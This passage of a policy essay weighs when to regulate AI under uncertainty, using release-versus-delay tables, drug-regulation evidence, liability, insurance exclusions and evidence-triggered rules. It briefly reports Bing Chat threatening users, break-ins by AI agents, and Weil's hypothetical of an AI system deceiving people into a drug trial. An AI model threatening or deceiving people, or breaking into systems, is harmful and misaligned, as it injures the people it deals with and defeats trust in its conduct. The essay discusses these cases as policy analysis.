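- **Release now.** The assistant prevents 800 deaths and, on average, causes 600.
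- **Release in stages.** For six months, only 5% of users get it. If the fault exists, this stage kills 300 people but has an 80% chance of revealing the fault before the full release. The assistant prevents 610 deaths and causes 150 on average.
- **Delay for a year.** Further tests have an 80% chance of finding the fault. The assistant prevents 400 deaths and causes 120 on average.

The first row of this table gives the net number of lives saved. The other rows change the assumptions.

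| Situation | Release now | Stages | Delay a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm builds up gradually, and tests can find the fault | 200 | **460** | 280 |
| Harm builds up gradually, but a year's delay reveals nothing | 200 | **460** | −200 |
| Harm is sudden and irreversible, and tests can find the fault | 200 | 10 | **280** |
| Harm is sudden and irreversible, and a year's delay reveals nothing | **200** | 10 | −200 |

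In the last two rows, the fault does all its damage in one event that nobody can stop, and a small release is as likely to trigger it as a large one. A staged release therefore gives no useful warning, and delay is the best option if the tests work. If they don't, delay postpones the risk without reducing it, and 400 people die during the delay whom the assistant would have saved.

Delay is better than immediate release when

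chance of a fault × chance that waiting reveals it × deaths it would cause > deaths the system would prevent during the wait

In the third row, the left side is 0.1 × 0.8 × 6,000 = 480, which is more than 400. If the chance of a fault were 8% instead of 10%, the left side would be 384 and immediate release would be better. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unknown fault that precisely, so people who agreed on everything else could still reasonably disagree about this case. The size of the harm can matter more than its probability. If the fault would kill 60,000 people, then even after a year of testing the assistant would be expected to cause 1,200 deaths and prevent 400, and it should stay off the market until better tests exist.

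### The case for waiting

If legislators write rules before they understand a danger, the rules may fail to cover it. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that California's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". SB 53, the law California passed instead, shows why this concern is reasonable. Legislators had to guess what a serious incident would look like, and officials later said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

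Early rules can also protect large companies from competition. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.02% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue spends 40%. Exempting small companies reduces this problem, but a small company can still release a dangerous model.

The strongest argument for waiting is that a slow approval process can kill people, and the best evidence for this comes from drug regulation. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments to the drug law. He concluded that patients lost more from the drugs they didn't get than they gained by avoiding useless ones. But the law can't explain the whole decline, because fewer new drugs appeared in other countries too.

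A later reform provides better evidence. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The first figure is rough because they converted it from economic gains rather than counting patients. Still, much of the earlier delay seems to have been time applications spent waiting for a reviewer, when nobody was learning anything about the drugs. The second row of the table covers this kind of delay.

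But the reform also set deadlines for reviewers, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. More staff could therefore let an AI regulator work faster without being less careful, but tighter deadlines alone might make it less careful.

The right amount of caution also depends on what happens to people who have to wait. The FDA usually accepts a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect passes its trial. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that about 24–28% would be better for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they recommended slightly more than 1%. By the same reasoning, regulators should decide faster on an AI system that detects sepsis than on one that writes advertisements, even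 if both are equally likely to fail.

Waiting for proof would also have done harm in the case of self-driving cars. A rule that required statistical proof of a lower death rate before release would have kept Waymo from driving most of the miles over which, by its own count, it avoided 841 injury crashes. Regulators may still prefer such rules, because the public is more likely to blame them for a harmful approval than for a delay.

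### The case for acting early

The argument for early action is strongest when nobody can reverse or pay for the harm, as in the third row of the table. Entrenchment strengthens the argument, because a rule that is cheap today may be very expensive once millions of people depend on the product (the Collingridge dilemma).

Governments that simply wait for evidence may also never get it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. It had no duty to, and a report would have been bad publicity.

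Experience can also reassure people for too long. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine straight successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

They also warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". But in all these cases the danger turned out to be real, unlike the feared escape of a modified microbe that led to the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA.

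Casper and colleagues' most useful idea is to distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that weak evidence is a reason to require registration, risk assessments and incident reports sooner, since these produce the missing evidence.

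This offers a partial way out of the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. In the second edition of their report (February 2026), Bengio and colleagues explain that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. They recommend no policy. The report's writing group included both Casper and Rishi Bommasani. Bommasani was the lead author of an article that Casper and colleagues criticise for its call for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy.

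A company can face the same dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Extra safeguards are easier to defend on weak evidence than a ban because much less is lost if the danger turns out not to exist.

Process rules have their own limits. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration duty "practically negligible", which is fair for a large developer that only has to fill in a form. Independent audits and continuous monitoring cost much more. A duty to provide information also does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous system while the evidence is still coming in.

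### Letting courts act first

Courts can hear cases about AI harms without waiting for a new law. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that existing legal principles, with small adjustments, can deal with many of these harms. A court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a design was defective without an explanation of the model's inner workings, which answers the usual objection that nobody can see why an AI system did what it did. They would apply different rules to different uses, since a self-driving car and a chatbot can do very different kinds of harm. The title of a podcast interview with them, *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* (2026), summarizes their case.

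The chatbot cases partly support them. OpenAI announced parental controls a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, long before any law required it to. Lawsuits can also bring out information. Ramakrishnan notes that several complaints accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch before a competitor. These are allegations, but they give courts a reason to demand the relevant documents. Courts act sooner than legislatures in such cases, but only after somebody has been hurt.

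In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes extending liability to disasters that no company could pay for. Weil would make developers strictly liable, as the law already does for people who keep tigers or blast with dynamite. When a small harm reveals a risk of a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The developer would pay for those injuries and also for having built a system that might have deceived people in a far more dangerous way.

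The extra charge has to cover the whole disaster, spread over the near misses that come before it:

punitive damages per near miss = cost of the disaster ÷ near misses expected per disaster

For a $10 trillion disaster with 1,000 near misses, this comes to $10 billion per near miss, which the largest developers might be able to pay. With only ten, it is $1 trillion per near miss, and liability fails for the same reason as before. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests considering an approval system like the FDA's if near misses are rare. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, which would be at least as hard as the risk assessments that companies already struggle with. A near miss that leaves nobody with a claim for damages would never reach a court.

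Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about strict liability but also doubts that courts can manage alone. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued that liability was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature, but the 2026 article calls for advance regulation because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging. It also suggests ways to improve liability. For example, courts could let a jury infer negligence when a chatbot encourages suicide, without further proof of what the company did wrong. Legislators could impose extra damages on a company that failed to look for the harm it caused, which would weaken the incentive not to investigate.

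The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make AI lawsuits easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, but only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They compensate individuals and not businesses, so they would not have helped Hugging Face.

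*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the recent break-ins by AI agents have revived the debate. Several members of the European Parliament say the law has gaps, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act is enough.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make liability work better, because it pays victims when a company can't and insurers may charge careless companies more. But insurers have begun to withdraw coverage for AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them in July as preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that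 most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

One of insurers' main fears is a fault that many companies share. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. Insurers can't solve this problem by selling more policies, because the claims are correlated.

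Abraham and Sharkey's *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Many existing policies already cover AI losses without mentioning them, and specialised policies are beginning to appear. Insurance against cyberattacks started the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This is good evidence that a market can develop for ordinary losses, but cyber insurers still exclude some of the largest ones. Since 2023, for example, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks that could disrupt a whole country.

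Broad AI exclusions in insurance policies would leave even ordinary losses uncovered. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach. If a clinic's policy excludes everything connected with AI, a patient harmed by the clinic's software may get nothing, even for a small claim. An exclusion limited to faults that affect many clients at once would avoid this.

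Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The warning weakens the argument that liability and insurance can deal with the largest harms on their own, although a company's warning to investors is not a forecast.

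### Rules that depend on later evidence

Legislators can also pass a rule now and make its start date, scope or continuation depend on later evidence, which someone then has to measure.

| Design | Who measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that start at a stated capability | The developer, a government institute or an independent tester | Tests miss the capability, or the developer stops just short of the threshold |
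| Duties that start at a stated incident rate | Usually the company | A company that looks less hard finds fewer incidents |
| Approval for limited use | The authority that grants it | The first users don't resemble later ones |
| Rules that expire unless renewed | The legislature | A useful rule lapses because nobody had time to renew it |
| Information duties first | The company, preferably with outside checks | Nobody reads the reports or acts on them |

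Anthropic has proposed a capability trigger. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones. Congress would have to define "significantly more capable" and decide who applies the definition. As in the table of release options, the wait would be worthwhile only if someone used it to learn something.

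If the government measures AI capabilities, outsiders will want to know how. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the capabilities of advanced models but is not releasing it. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the evaluation, but it also prevents outsiders from checking that officials treat every company alike.

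Computing power is easier to measure than capability. Casper and colleagues defend using it to trigger process rules, since a mistake would only mean some unnecessary paperwork. But it is a poor trigger for a ban. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, and a threshold based only on computing power used in that training would miss those improvements.

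A rule triggered by reported incidents can take effect very late if most harm goes unreported. Suppose a licensing duty begins after ten reported injuries. If the company hears of only 3% of injuries, as in the earlier example, about 330 people will have been hurt by then. A company that looked carefully for injuries would also reach the trigger sooner than a careless competitor with an equally dangerous product. Regulators could avoid penalising the careful company by using data that neither company controls, such as a sample of hospital records or, for robotaxis, footage from school bus cameras.

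Limited approval lets some people benefit from a system while evidence about it is still being collected. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first restricted GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed, and opened the model to the public on 9 July 2026. Trusted partners differ from the general public, so each wider approval should depend on evidence about the people who will get access next.

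Rules that expire force legislators to reconsider them. For example, Congress has to renew the FDA's fee programme every five years. This has let Congress change the programme several times, but it also gives the industry influence at each renewal, because losing the fees would leave the agency short of staff. A period without disasters is also weak evidence that a rule against rare disasters is unnecessary. If a disaster would happen once in 20 years on average without the rule, there would still be a 78% chance of none in five years.

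Requiring information first is often the easiest option to justify, but it works only if the information is honest. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers against describing a product's dangers in emails, because a plaintiff's lawyer might use them in court. They list 15 measures that would produce better evidence, including model registration, independent risk assessments, monitoring reports and protection for whistleblowers. Courts could also compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors and make a company with unusually thin records explain why. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted nine of the 15 measures as fully adopted by the EU and five as partly adopted, while the US federal government had fully adopted only one, a national AI institute. California has since added incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

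Companies may object that such duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. Legislators may also do nothing even if the evidence is alarming, as they often have with other hazards. They could guard against this by writing the next step into the same law, such as a compulsory licence if independent audits find a failure rate above a stated limit.
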